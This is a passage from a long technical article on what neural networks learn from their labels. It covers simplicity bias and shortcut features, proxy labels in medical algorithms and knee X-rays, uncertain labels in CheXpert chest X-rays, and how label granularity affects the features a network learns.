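So the vehicles did not influence the outputs, although the networks may still have represented them. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extends the experiment to ten classes, each with its own digit and kind of photograph, and again finds that the networks relied mainly on the digit.

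The networks still used only the simple feature when the artificial data also contained 249 complex, five-band features that matched the label. Shah and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer leaves its weights on the complex feature, here one with three bands, close to their random starting values.

The bias can lower accuracy even on new data from the same distribution as the training data. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and each of many seven-band features did so every time. Networks with one or two hidden layers were at least 98% accurate on the training examples but only 94 to 95% accurate on new ones. Their accuracy fell to chance when Shah and colleagues randomised the simple feature, so they must have memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature left undecided. Networks with the same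 architectures reached 100% when trained on data without the simple feature. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not solve the problem.

Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, found a similar loss with real images, including tissue samples, fabrics and ground surfaces. The class of such an image depends on fine patterns, but networks trained on these images relied mostly on a few low-frequency components, which describe gradual changes across the picture such as shading. Removing these components from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10%, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10, whose classes are everyday objects. How much simplicity bias reduces accuracy therefore depends on how well the easy features suit the task.

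### Predictivity and availability

In the theory of Pezeshki and colleagues, a feature's strength combines its reliability and its size. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial data in which they could vary the two separately. They call reliability "predictivity" and define it as the probability that the feature indicates the correct label. Size affects the feature's "availability", which is how easy it is to extract.

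For each example they drew two random numbers, s for the shortcut feature and c for the core feature. Each tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. They then combined the two into an input x of 100 numbers:

x = a · s · u + b · c · v

Here u and v are fixed random directions, and a and b are amplification factors. A larger factor makes a feature more available without making it more reliable. Hermann and colleagues also changed availability by nesting, which means passing a feature through one or more random non-linear layers before adding it to the input, so that a network had to undo more computation to recover it.

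To measure which feature a trained network used, they gave it 900 inputs that covered all combinations of s and c evenly. If ŷ is the network's answer, coded as +1 or −1, then

reliance = |average of ŷ · sign(s)| − |average of ŷ · sign(c)|

The result is +1 for a network that follows only the shortcut and −1 for one that follows only the core feature. Some use of the shortcut may be justified, however, since it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the statistically optimal classifier for the same data:

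shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

In one of the main tests, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the shortcut 0.85, with a correlation of 0.6 between them within each class. The optimal classifier for this data gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut, is right 90.7% of the time, and has a reliance of about −0.67. Shortcut bias measures departure from the best use of the data, so a network can have a considerable bias and still follow the core feature more often than the shortcut.

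When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks with eight layers favoured whichever had the larger amplification. They still showed a shortcut bias when the shortcut's predictivity was 0.85 and the amplification ratio was 64-fold. When Hermann and colleagues kept these data fixed and varied the network, the bias grew with depth. The 2015 review proposed depth as the way to separate relevant from irrelevant variation, but here it increased the bias towards the less reliable of two relevant features. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification, in that networks favoured a directly accessible feature over one behind several non-linear layers.

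Non-linear hidden units also produced a larger bias than linear ones in networks of the same size, with equal predictivity and a 32-fold ratio. Linear networks with one hidden layer were almost unbiased over a wide range of settings, as the calculation with noisy features suggests. A single layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative sums with zero, was enough to produce a clear bias.

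Hermann and colleagues support this with a theory of very wide two-layer networks. In linear ones, amplification makes no difference to how sensitive the output is to each feature. In ReLU networks, the output is more sensitive to the feature for which

amplification × distance between the class averages

is larger. The distance grows with predictivity. For the two features in the main test, the distances stand in a ratio of 1.04 to 1.28, so by this formula a 1.24-fold amplification already makes up for the shortcut's lower reliability. The formula gives the direction of the bias and not its size, and its derivation approximates the network and assumes that examples of one class lie close together.

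Hermann and colleagues then tested image classifiers. Each image contained a circle, whose colour was the shortcut feature, and a square, whose colour was the core feature. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging the circle to as much as five times its original area. When both colours were equally predictive, the shortcut bias of a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, rose with the size of the circle. With the circle four times as large as the square, the bias persisted even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably than the square's.

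Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may help explain why networks rely on them so much. On the Waterbirds images, a ResNet-18 was far more sensitive to the background than was justified by how well the background predicted the label. Hermann and colleagues made the background less available by enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the scenery or removing colour from the scenery. Each change made the network more accurate on birds in front of the wrong background, without any change to the labels.

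### Why common features keep their influence

Two accounts from 2026 try to predict which feature a network will use. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, work with the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one example x′ changes the output for another example x:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

If the gradients of the output f with respect to the weights barely change during training, as in lazy training, the remaining error splits into independent patterns called eigenfunctions. With squared error, each pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training time, so patterns with larger eigenvalues shrink faster. Lim and colleagues treat these patterns as the network's features.

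They consider data that form clusters of unequal size. In Waterbirds, for instance, 95% of the water birds in the training set appear in front of water and only 5% in front of land. For a linear network, they show that the patterns belonging to large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also show that the advantage can outlast training. In the simplest case, in which the averages of the clusters are at right angles to one another, the trained network gives each cluster's direction a weight with the magnitude

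πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the length of its average, and σ² is the variance within clusters. Take one cluster with 95% of the data and another with 5%, and let m be 1 for both. If σ² is 1, their weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If σ² is only 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.83. A common feature therefore keeps most of its advantage when the examples are widely scattered and loses it when they are tightly clustered.

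This seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found almost no shortcut bias in linear networks and attributed the bias to non-linearity. The disagreement is partly due to what the two groups measure. Hermann and colleagues vary the size of a feature and count only the reliance that exceeds the optimum for the training data. Lim and colleagues vary how many examples carry the feature and measure its total influence. The weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are already the best a linear model can do on the training data, so Hermann and colleagues' measure might show little or no bias even though the network would fail on water birds in front of land. The rest of the disagreement concerns the assumption that examples of one class lie close together, which Lim and colleagues argue is unrealistic and removes the effect they describe.

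Lim and colleagues also question how far a penalty on large outputs can help. Some researchers think shortcut learning happens mainly because the logarithmic loss keeps pushing the scores higher, which such a penalty prevents. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network trained on squared error learns the same balance between features with or without the penalty, and that a strong penalty brings a network trained on the logarithmic loss to that balance. The improvements Pezeshki and colleagues measured are compatible with this result, since a penalty can reduce reliance on a shortcut without eliminating it.

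The evidence beyond linear networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues tested two-layer ReLU networks on artificial clusters and on digits marked with a colour or a patch, and a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and photographs of faces. They compared the true labels with "shortcut labels". On Waterbirds, for example, a shortcut label is "water bird" only if the image shows a water bird in front of water. The shortcut labels were better aligned with the patterns that, according to the kernel, the network should learn fastest. But Lim and colleagues made these labels after looking at the networks' predictions, and the labels fitted those predictions only slightly better than the true labels did. The figures were about 83% against 82% on Waterbirds, and 95.3% against 95.1% on the faces.

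Li and colleagues object that the kernel approach treats the gradients as fixed, and they model how the examples' influence on training changes over time. They conclude that training on the whole dataset at once favours shortcuts, while the noise of small batches favours core features. On coloured digits, their networks learned colour before the digits. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and adding random noise to the images increased it. The theory assumes that the network contains separate parts for the core and shortcut features.

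### What more data changes

In the analysis by Lim and colleagues, the shares of the clusters matter and the total number of examples does not. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict that the number of examples can decide which feature a network uses. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule is wrong or uncertain:

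total bits = bits for the rule + N × (bits per label that remain)

N is the number of training examples. A complex rule is expensive to state but may leave fewer bits per label. It becomes the cheaper choice when

N > (extra bits for the complex rule) / (bits saved per label)

Suppose colour gives the right label for 75% of the digits and shape for all of them. With a rule based on colour, encoding each label still takes about 0.81 bits, compared with none for a rule based on shape. If the shape rule took 1,000 more bits to state, a learner minimising the total number of bits would switch from colour to shape at about 1,230 examples. When the simple feature is always right, as in the paired images of Shah and colleagues, the complex one saves no bits on the labels, so the learner would never switch, however much data it had.

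To estimate how hard a rule is to learn, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the networks' excess errors as the number of examples grew. A rule is simple in this sense if a network can learn it from few examples. This measure of availability depends on both the feature and the network.

The theory also predicts that more data can make a network less robust. In a second set of images, shape matched the label only 85% of the time, and colour was useless on its own because its meaning was reversed in half of the images. A pattern in the last column of pixels showed which meaning applied, so pattern and colour together always gave the right label. To use them, however, a network had to memorise 100 patterns, which would not help in a new setting. With an intermediate number of examples, enough to learn the shapes but too few to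 justify memorising the patterns, the networks relied on shape. With more examples, they switched to the patterns.

Across many variations of the two tasks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the theory predicts a sudden switch, and real networks switched gradually. The tests used small fully connected networks on 32-by-32-pixel digit images, because estimating the cost of a rule requires training many networks from scratch. The theory also compares rules that use separate features, while natural images contain many partly reliable features that a network can combine.

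The training method may also fail to find the shortest description. Paren used features based on parity, which extends the XOR feature to more entries. Each input is a list of zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd number of ones. Longer lists make the feature less available, and random errors in the labels make it less predictive. Paren trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for 10,000 steps on lists of 18 entries. With 8,000 training examples, a transformer was right on 76% of new lists. With 80,000, it performed at chance, even on the training examples. Larger and more varied training sets slowed training so much that it ended before the transformer had found the feature.

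When Paren let the number of steps grow with the data, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy on the 18-entry lists. Some slowdown remained on lists of 22 entries, where transformers fitted 90% of the training labels with 24,000 examples but only 77% with 240,000, despite ten times as many steps. Fully connected networks generally improved with more data, but they also differed from the transformers in size and training settings.

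Paren also let two parity features compete. One had eight entries and predicted the label correctly 85% of the time, while the length and reliability of the other varied. Networks trained on small datasets often failed to use the better feature. With at least 80,000 examples, and with transformers trained for more steps on larger datasets, both types of network used the better feature in every case, as the description-length account predicts.

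## Choosing what the label stands for

In artificial data like Paren's, researchers decide what the label means, so a network that predicts it well has done what they wanted, apart from any errors they added on purpose. With real-world data, designers often want to predict something that nobody has recorded, such as how ill a patient will be next year. They train instead on a recorded quantity that stands in for it, such as the patient's medical bills for that year. The thing they want to predict, here illness, is called the target construct, and the recorded stand-in is called a proxy label.

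### What a network learns from a proxy

Write T for the target construct and P for the proxy label, both on the same scale, and call the difference G = P − T the gap. With squared error, the best possible prediction for an input x is the average of P over all cases with that input. Since P = T + G, this means

best prediction for x = (average of T given x) + (average of G given x)

Suppose every patient in a group needs $10,000 of care a year. Those who live near a hospital receive that much on average, give or take $2,000 for accidental reasons, while those who live far away receive $7,000. If the inputs reveal where a patient lives, a well-trained network predicts $10,000 for the nearby patients and $7,000 for the distant ones. The accidental variation averages out, but the network learns the $3,000 shortfall because the inputs predict it. If the inputs contained no information about distance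 and half the patients lived far away, the network would predict $8,500 for everyone. That is too low, but it wouldn't rank nearby patients above distant ones who are equally ill.

More data and a larger network only bring the prediction closer to the average of P, which includes the gap. Ordinary testing doesn't expose the problem, because the test labels are bills too. A learned gap can be harder to notice than a shortcut, because a network that underestimates distant patients can pass a test even at another hospital if distance reduces treatment there too.

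### Medical costs as a stand-in for illness

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm, using data on 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its programme.

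The algorithm treated the two groups alike when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, costs in the following year averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Costs didn't reflect this difference because Black patients generated $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical obstacles, such as transport and childcare, and to mistrust and bias between patients and doctors. The algorithm did not receive race as an input, but other entries in the claims evidently predicted enough of the shortfall in costs for the scores to reproduce it.

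To see how the choice of label affected the results, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients. One predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the conditions model. Switching labels reduced accuracy most for costs, with the top 3% accounting for 16.5% of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the conditions model.

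The same work's more famous figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, came from a simulation, not a retrained model. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold.

The experiment is good evidence that the choice of target matters, because changing the target altered how the models ranked patients. But people had defined the inputs, such as diagnosis codes, prescriptions and past costs, before training began, so the results cannot show whether changing the target would also lead a deep network to learn new features from images.

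### Knee X-rays and reported pain

Pierson and colleagues (2021) tested that with knee X-rays. Radiologists rate osteoarthritis, the wearing down of a joint, on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale from 0 to 4, based on visible changes such as bony growths and a narrower space between the bones. The scale's developers worked with White British patients in the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report considerably more pain than White patients with the same grade. Researchers have often attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but it could instead come from something in the knee that the grade doesn't measure.

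The data came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American study that followed people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. Pierson and colleagues used 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. Each observation included an X-ray and a pain score from a questionnaire, on which 100 means no pain and 0 means extreme pain. They fine-tuned a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and tested it on 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

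The network's main task was to predict the pain score, but it also had to predict 19 things that radiologists record, including the grade:

loss = (pain − predicted pain)² + λ · Σ (radiological feature − predicted feature)²

The constant λ sets how much the radiologists' labels count. These labels therefore helped shape the representation, although the network's only input was the X-ray.

Pierson and colleagues then compared the predicted pain with the radiologists' grade as two rival measures of severity. For each measure they fitted

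pain = α + β · group + γ · severity

where group marks, for instance, whether the patient is Black. The coefficient β is the difference in pain that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad by that measure. The results for three groupings, in points on the pain scale, were:

| Grouping | Difference in pain | Remaining after the grade | Remaining after the network's prediction | Explained by the grade | Explained by the network |
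|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The network's advantage over the five-level grade did not come only from its finer scale. When Pierson and colleagues sorted the predictions into five bins of the same sizes as the grades, the binned version still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did. The binned predictions matched the grade on only 49% of knees. The 19 radiological features together accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but controlling for them hardly changed the relation between those predictions and pain. So the network used information in the X-rays that the radiologists' measures do not capture, though Pierson and colleagues could not determine what it was.

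The variety of patients in the training data also mattered. To test this separately from the label, Pierson and colleagues kept the pain label and changed the training images. One training set contained no Black patients. Five others were the same size but kept the Black patients and left out a random selection of the rest. The network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial difference as the grade did when trained without Black patients, and 4.9 times as much on average when trained with them.

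A network could account for the racial difference by recognising race from the X-ray and predicting more pain for Black patients, without finding any damage in the joint. The network trained without Black patients cannot have learned that association. Its factor of 2.3 corresponds to about 20% of the difference, which is a cautious estimate of the effect of changing the label alone. The rest of the 43% depended on who was in the training set. Some of that remainder may come from the network recognising race, but the network that accounted for 43% also predicted pain better than the grade did both among Black patients and among the other patients.

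Pierson and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict the radiologists' grades from the same X-rays, but only to check their procedure. Its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in the grades (an R² of 0.87). A network that follows the grades so closely very probably misses most of what they leave out, however accurate it looks on its test set.

The choice of measure could affect treatment. In a simulation, Pierson and colleagues considered a knee potentially eligible for replacement surgery if the pain was severe and the grade was at least 3. By this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees qualified. When they replaced the grade with the network's prediction, keeping the total number of knees rated severe the same, 22% qualified. They call this analysis speculative because the data did not include the surgeons' decisions.

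### Pain from outside the knee

Pain is also a proxy if the label is meant to measure joint damage. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) lists stress, coping skills and other illnesses among the factors that make the same knee damage hurt more in one patient than in another. Replacing the grade with the pain score may therefore introduce a different mismatch between the label and the damage.

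How much harm this does depends on whether the outside causes are related to anything visible in the X-ray. If stress is not, its contribution to the pain score averages out, like the accidental differences in the hospital example. Stress then makes the network less accurate and slower to learn, but it doesn't push predictions up for one kind of knee and down for another.

Accuracy was low. The predictions of Pierson and colleagues had an R² of 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the grade. Hill and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 on single knees from the same Osteoarthritis Initiative and reached 0.14. Most of the variation in reported pain was therefore unexplained. This may be because some of it arose outside the knee, because X-rays show bone much better than soft tissue, or because people answer questionnaires inconsistently. The similar results from the two teams are reassuring about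 the method, but they do not show that it works for patients outside the Initiative.

Hill and colleagues also looked at knees whose pain did not match their grade. Of 3,668 test knees with grade 0, 710 were clearly painful, and the network identified 404 of them, about as many as it would have found by flagging 57% of knees at random. Of 327 knees with grade 4, 88 caused little pain, and it identified 13. Across all grades, and with a slightly different threshold for pain, the network flagged 62% of the painful knees and 39% of the others, so it had found a real but modest signal.

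Causes that do leave a trace are more troublesome. Body weight, for example, is related to pain and is probably detectable in a knee X-ray. If heavier patients also have more pain for reasons unconnected with the joint, the network will learn to predict that extra pain from signs of weight. Pierson and colleagues checked for this by adding the patients' age, sex, weight relative to height, smoking, recruitment site and several other variables to the regression. These variables explained 32% of the variation in the network's predictions. The coefficient linking predicted to reported pain fell from 0.94 to 0.77, so most of the relation remained, although a regression can only correct for causes that have been measured. The network also outperformed the grade within every band of body weight.

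Hill and colleagues propose treating the share of pain that a network can predict from an image as a lower limit on the share that originates in the knee. That would be correct if X-rays showed only the state of the joint. But they also show signs of weight and probably age, so part of the predictable pain may have other causes, and the share that originates in the knee could be below the proposed limit.

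These findings don't show that the grade is the better label. Surgeons deciding on a knee replacement need to know how much of the pain comes from tissue that the operation would remove, and neither the grade nor the pain score measures that directly. A follow-up result somewhat favours the network's prediction. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was worse by one standard deviation had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. The network therefore learned something more lasting than how patients felt on the day they answered the questionnaire. A direct test would compare how much pain the operation relieves in patients whom the two measures rank differently.

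### Uncertain findings in chest X-rays

Once designers have decided what a label should stand for, they still have to turn records into labels. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) used a program to label 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients by searching radiologists' written reports for 14 observations. The program marked an observation as positive, negative or uncertain, depending on the wording. "No evidence of" made it negative and "may represent" made it uncertain. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, uncertain labels were almost twice as common as positive ones.

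A network that answers yes or no cannot train on "uncertain" directly. Take all X-rays that look like x, and let a be the share with a positive label, n the share with a negative label and u the share with an uncertain one. A network trained on the logarithmic loss learns to output the share of positive labels among the examples that count, so the three simplest rules lead to different answers:

uncertain counts as positive: a + u
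uncertain counts as negative: a
uncertain labels ignored: a / (a + n)

An X-ray with a = 0.3, n = 0.3 and u = 0.4 gets outputs of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.5 under the three rules. A second X-ray with a = 0.4 and u = 0 gets 0.4 under every rule, so it ranks above the first if uncertain labels count as negative and below it otherwise.

Irvin and colleagues tried these rules and two others on the same architecture, a DenseNet121. One of the additional rules replaced the uncertain labels with probabilities predicted by a network trained without those labels. The other treated "uncertain" as a third class. The table reports the AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Three radiologists determined the correct answers for the 200 test cases.

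| Finding | Ignored | Negative | Positive | Network's own estimate | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.818 | 0.811 | **0.858** | 0.833 | 0.821 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | **0.854** |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | **0.939** | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | **0.941** | 0.935 | 0.928 |
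| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | **0.936** |

No rule was best for every finding, and with only 200 cases, the gap between the best and worst rules was statistically significant just for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. The way radiologists write may explain why counting uncertain labels as positive gave the best result for atelectasis and the worst for consolidation. Irvin and colleagues suspect that radiologists who write "possible atelectasis" usually consider it the most likely finding. Reports also often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation", which the program labeled as uncertain for both. The expert panel often decided that these X-rays showed atelectasis but not consolidation.

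Many of the uncertain cardiomegaly cases were borderline, with reports such as "minimal cardiac enlargement". At test time, Irvin and colleagues divided the third-class network's probability for "positive" by the sum of its probabilities for "positive" and "negative". In the ideal case this gives a / (a + n), the same value a network learns when it ignores the uncertain labels. Yet the third-class network had an AUC of 0.854, compared with 0.828 for the network that ignored those labels. Irvin and colleagues suggest that training on borderline cases as a separate class helped the network tell them from clear ones. If so, the extra label improved the features the network learned, not just how it combined them into an answer.

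The final model also illustrates how label errors average out. On 500 further cases, Irvin and colleagues compared it with labels taken from the reports, using the majority view of five radiologists as the standard. For every finding except atelectasis, the model did at least as well as the report labels, even when the researchers counted every uncertain label as correct. A network can outperform the kind of label it trained on if the errors in those labels are unrelated to the image, but it cannot average out errors caused by a habit of wording that goes with a particular appearance of the lung.

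Researchers still use these rules, and small differences in how they apply them change the training data. *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025) describes the "ignore" rule as leaving out every record with any uncertain finding. Irvin and colleagues kept such records and left only the uncertain finding out of the loss.

### Faces and objects

The medical comparisons show a label's effect mainly in a network's outputs, but research on face recognition also examines what happens inside the network. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) compared networks trained to recognise individual faces with networks trained to recognise kinds of object. Each kind did poorly at the other's task. A single network trained on both tasks developed largely separate systems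 for faces and objects, although nothing in its design required this.

These networks differed in the number of faces they trained on as well as in their labels, since a network that learns to name people trains on far more faces. That number has an effect of its own. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) varied how much experience of faces its networks received. Networks trained on more upright faces from one group of people became more specialised for such faces. Their performance dropped more when a face was upside down or belonged to another group, as happens with human observers.

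*Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained to recognise individual faces with control networks trained to recognise objects and detect faces, with a matching amount of experience of faces. In the detection task, photographs of two different people have the same correct answer, as a Samoyed and a wolf would under the label "white canine". Only the networks trained to recognise individuals showed the typical features of human face perception, including difficulty with upside-down faces and with faces from less familiar races. Exposure to faces therefore did not produce these features unless the labels required the network to tell one person from another.

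The effect isn't special to faces, since a network that Dobs and colleagues trained to distinguish cars also did worse when the cars were upside down. Networks trained on inverted faces, unlike people, did worse with upright ones.

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, used a similar approach to study objects that happen to look like faces. They trained networks on different combinations of four tasks (identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects) and compared the networks' representations with recordings of human brain activity. How a network represented a face-like object depended on which tasks it had learned, especially whether it had learned to categorise objects, so labels for one kind of thing can affect how a network represents another.

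## How finely the classes are divided

The detection and identification tasks in the face experiments differed in label granularity, which is how finely the labels divide the examples into classes. A coarse label such as "dog" covers many subclasses, which are distinct kinds of example within one class, whether or not they have their own labels. Even when a coarse label is correct, it does not directly train the network to distinguish the subclasses.

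### A tenth of the push

If equal numbers of Samoyeds and wolves get the label "white canine", the training updates to the weight on breed cancel out, as they did for pose in the earlier table.

Many features that mark a subclass are less balanced than this and still help a little with the coarse label. Take 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of cats, with ten equally common breeds of each. All the dogs have a dog's muzzle, and only the 100 Samoyeds have a curled tail. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent. With the labels "dog" and "cat", training starts at p = 0.5, so the error on every dog is 0.5 and the total pushes are

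muzzle: 1,000 × 0.5 = 500
curled tail: 100 × 0.5 = 50

The tail is as good a sign of a dog as the muzzle whenever it appears, but its weight grows a tenth as fast because it appears a tenth as often. As the muzzle's weight grows, the error on all dogs shrinks, including the Samoyeds, so the tail's weight never catches up, which is another case of gradient starvation. If the muzzle eventually adds 5 to the score, a photograph that shows only the muzzle gets a probability of 99% for "dog". The tail adds only about 0.5, so a photograph that shows only the tail gets 62%, and a faint hint of a cat elsewhere in the picture can change the answer.

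When each of the twenty breeds has its own label and score, each starts with a probability of 1/20, so the error for the Samoyed score is 0.95 on Samoyeds and −0.05 on all other animals. The 100 Samoyeds push the muzzle and tail weights up equally, by 100 × 0.95 = 95. The other 900 dogs also have muzzles, so they push the muzzle weight back down by 900 × 0.05 = 45, which leaves a total of 50. The tail's total push, previously ten times weaker than the muzzle's, is now almost twice as large.

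### A theorem about common and rare features

*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this argument for networks that learn their own features. In its model, an image is a collection of patches, each a list of d numbers. Each of the two classes has k equally common subclasses. A few patches contain a feature common to the whole class, about as many contain a feature specific to the subclass, and the rest contain only noise. All features are equally strong and at right angles to one another.

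Images of this kind are "easy". A "hard" image lacks the common feature. It also contains faint traces of the other class's common feature and one patch of unusually strong noise, so only the subclass feature can give the right answer. Training uses easy images only, and the test asks for the coarse class. Hong and colleagues proved two results for large d:

- With coarse labels, the error on easy test images approaches zero, but the error on hard ones stays above a fixed level, however long training continues within a limit that grows as a power of d.
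- With subclass labels, the error on both kinds approaches zero.

The proof follows the hidden units. At the start, each feature happens to activate a small group of units, and these groups respond about equally strongly to common and subclass features. With coarse labels, the units for the common feature grow about k times as fast, because their feature appears k times as often. By the end of training, the responses are of the order of

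common feature: log d
subclass feature: at most (log d) / k

The theorem requires k to exceed a certain power of log d, so the second response shrinks towards zero as d grows. With subclass labels, both groups grow at similar speeds. (The result for subclass labels also needs k to be no larger than d^0.4.)

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive. The network has one hidden layer, its output weights stay fixed, and each class has its own hidden units, so classes cannot share features as they do in practice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that leaving all hard images out of training exaggerates the effect. The theorem is still informative because it describes rich training, in which the hidden features change substantially. Pezeshki and colleagues could not address the question with their kernel approach, which assumes that these features barely change.

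### From 21,843 labels to 38

Hong and colleagues also tested the effect of label granularity on real photographs. They pretrained vision transformers on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the ImageNet challenge dataset and has 12.7 million training images and 21,843 labels. The labels come from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, so the researchers could make them coarser by moving up the hierarchy while keeping the images the same. They then adapted each network to the challenge's 1,000 categories, either by fine-tuning all its weights or by freezing it and fitting a linear probe.

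| Labels in pretraining | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Accuracy of a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| 5,995 | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| 2,281 | 80.3% | 75.7% |
| 519 | 77.5% | 69.0% |
| 160 | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| 38 | 72.8% | 57.4% |

The probe lost 24 points between the first row and the last, and fine-tuning lost 10. Fine-tuning can recover part of the loss because the 1,000 new labels let the network learn features that pretraining had neglected, while the probe can use only the features the network already has. Hong and colleagues could do only one pretraining run for each row, but the decline is steady enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. In an earlier version of the same work, *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) point out that pretraining with roughly 1,000 classes was hardly better than training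 on the 1,000-category collection alone, although ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images.

However, the theorem does not cover the lower rows. It concerns labels that are finer than the final test requires, but pretraining with 519 labels or fewer must merge categories that the test separates. A second experiment, in which the final task was to say whether a photograph showed a living thing, matches the theorem better. A network trained on that yes-or-no label was wrong on 7.9% of images, compared with 7.6% after pretraining with 38 labels and 6.6% after pretraining with all 21,843.

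That advantage depended on fine-tuning. When Hong and colleagues froze the networks and fitted only a linear classifier, the network pretrained on the yes-or-no label reached 91.7% accuracy, and the one pretrained on 21,843 labels reached 87.5%. Presumably, coarse training had arranged the representation along the one distinction the task needed, while training on finer labels had produced more features but spread them over many directions.

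Some of the ordinary ImageNet classes are themselves coarse. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) examined how much pretraining on ImageNet helps with other collections of photographs. On Stanford Cars, where a network must distinguish 196 cars by make, model and year, an Inception v4 network reached 92.7% accuracy when trained from random weights and 93.3% when pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet sorts its cars into just ten classes, such as "sports car", but it has 12,455 training images of them, compared with 8,144 in Stanford Cars, so a shortage of car images cannot explain the small gain. The gain was similarly small on a collection of 100 types of aircraft, where pretraining raised accuracy from 88.8% to 89.0%.

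The coarse car classes are a plausible but untested explanation, because Kornblith and colleagues did not change ImageNet's labels. The accuracy benefit of pretraining also shrank quickly as the new dataset grew, and a few dozen images per class could be enough for training from scratch to catch up. Pretraining still helped with cars and aircraft, because fine-tuned networks needed far fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy as networks trained from scratch.

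### When finer labels stop helping

If coarse labels already require a network to learn many features, finer ones have less to add. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained networks on either coarse or fine labels and always scored them on the coarse ones, counting "Siamese" as correct for any cat. On a task of separating fruit from vegetables, 17 fine labels raised accuracy from 89.7% to 93.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs in 20 broader groups, the gain depended on how many groups were included:

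| Coarse classes | Accuracy with coarse labels | Gain from fine labels (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.53% | 2.69 |
| 10 | 81.42% | 2.02 |
| 15 | 85.14% | 0.16 |
| 20 | 85.04% | 0.01 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the growing number of coarse classes, but the kind of class changed as well. The first five classes were all groups of mammals, and the first ten were all groups of animals. Plants and vehicles appeared only when the number rose to 15, which is also when most of the gain disappeared. Groups of mammals are easy to confuse with one another, so extra features help more in telling them apart than in telling mammals from trees.

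Their other results support this second explanation. They propose a measure called the average confusion ratio:

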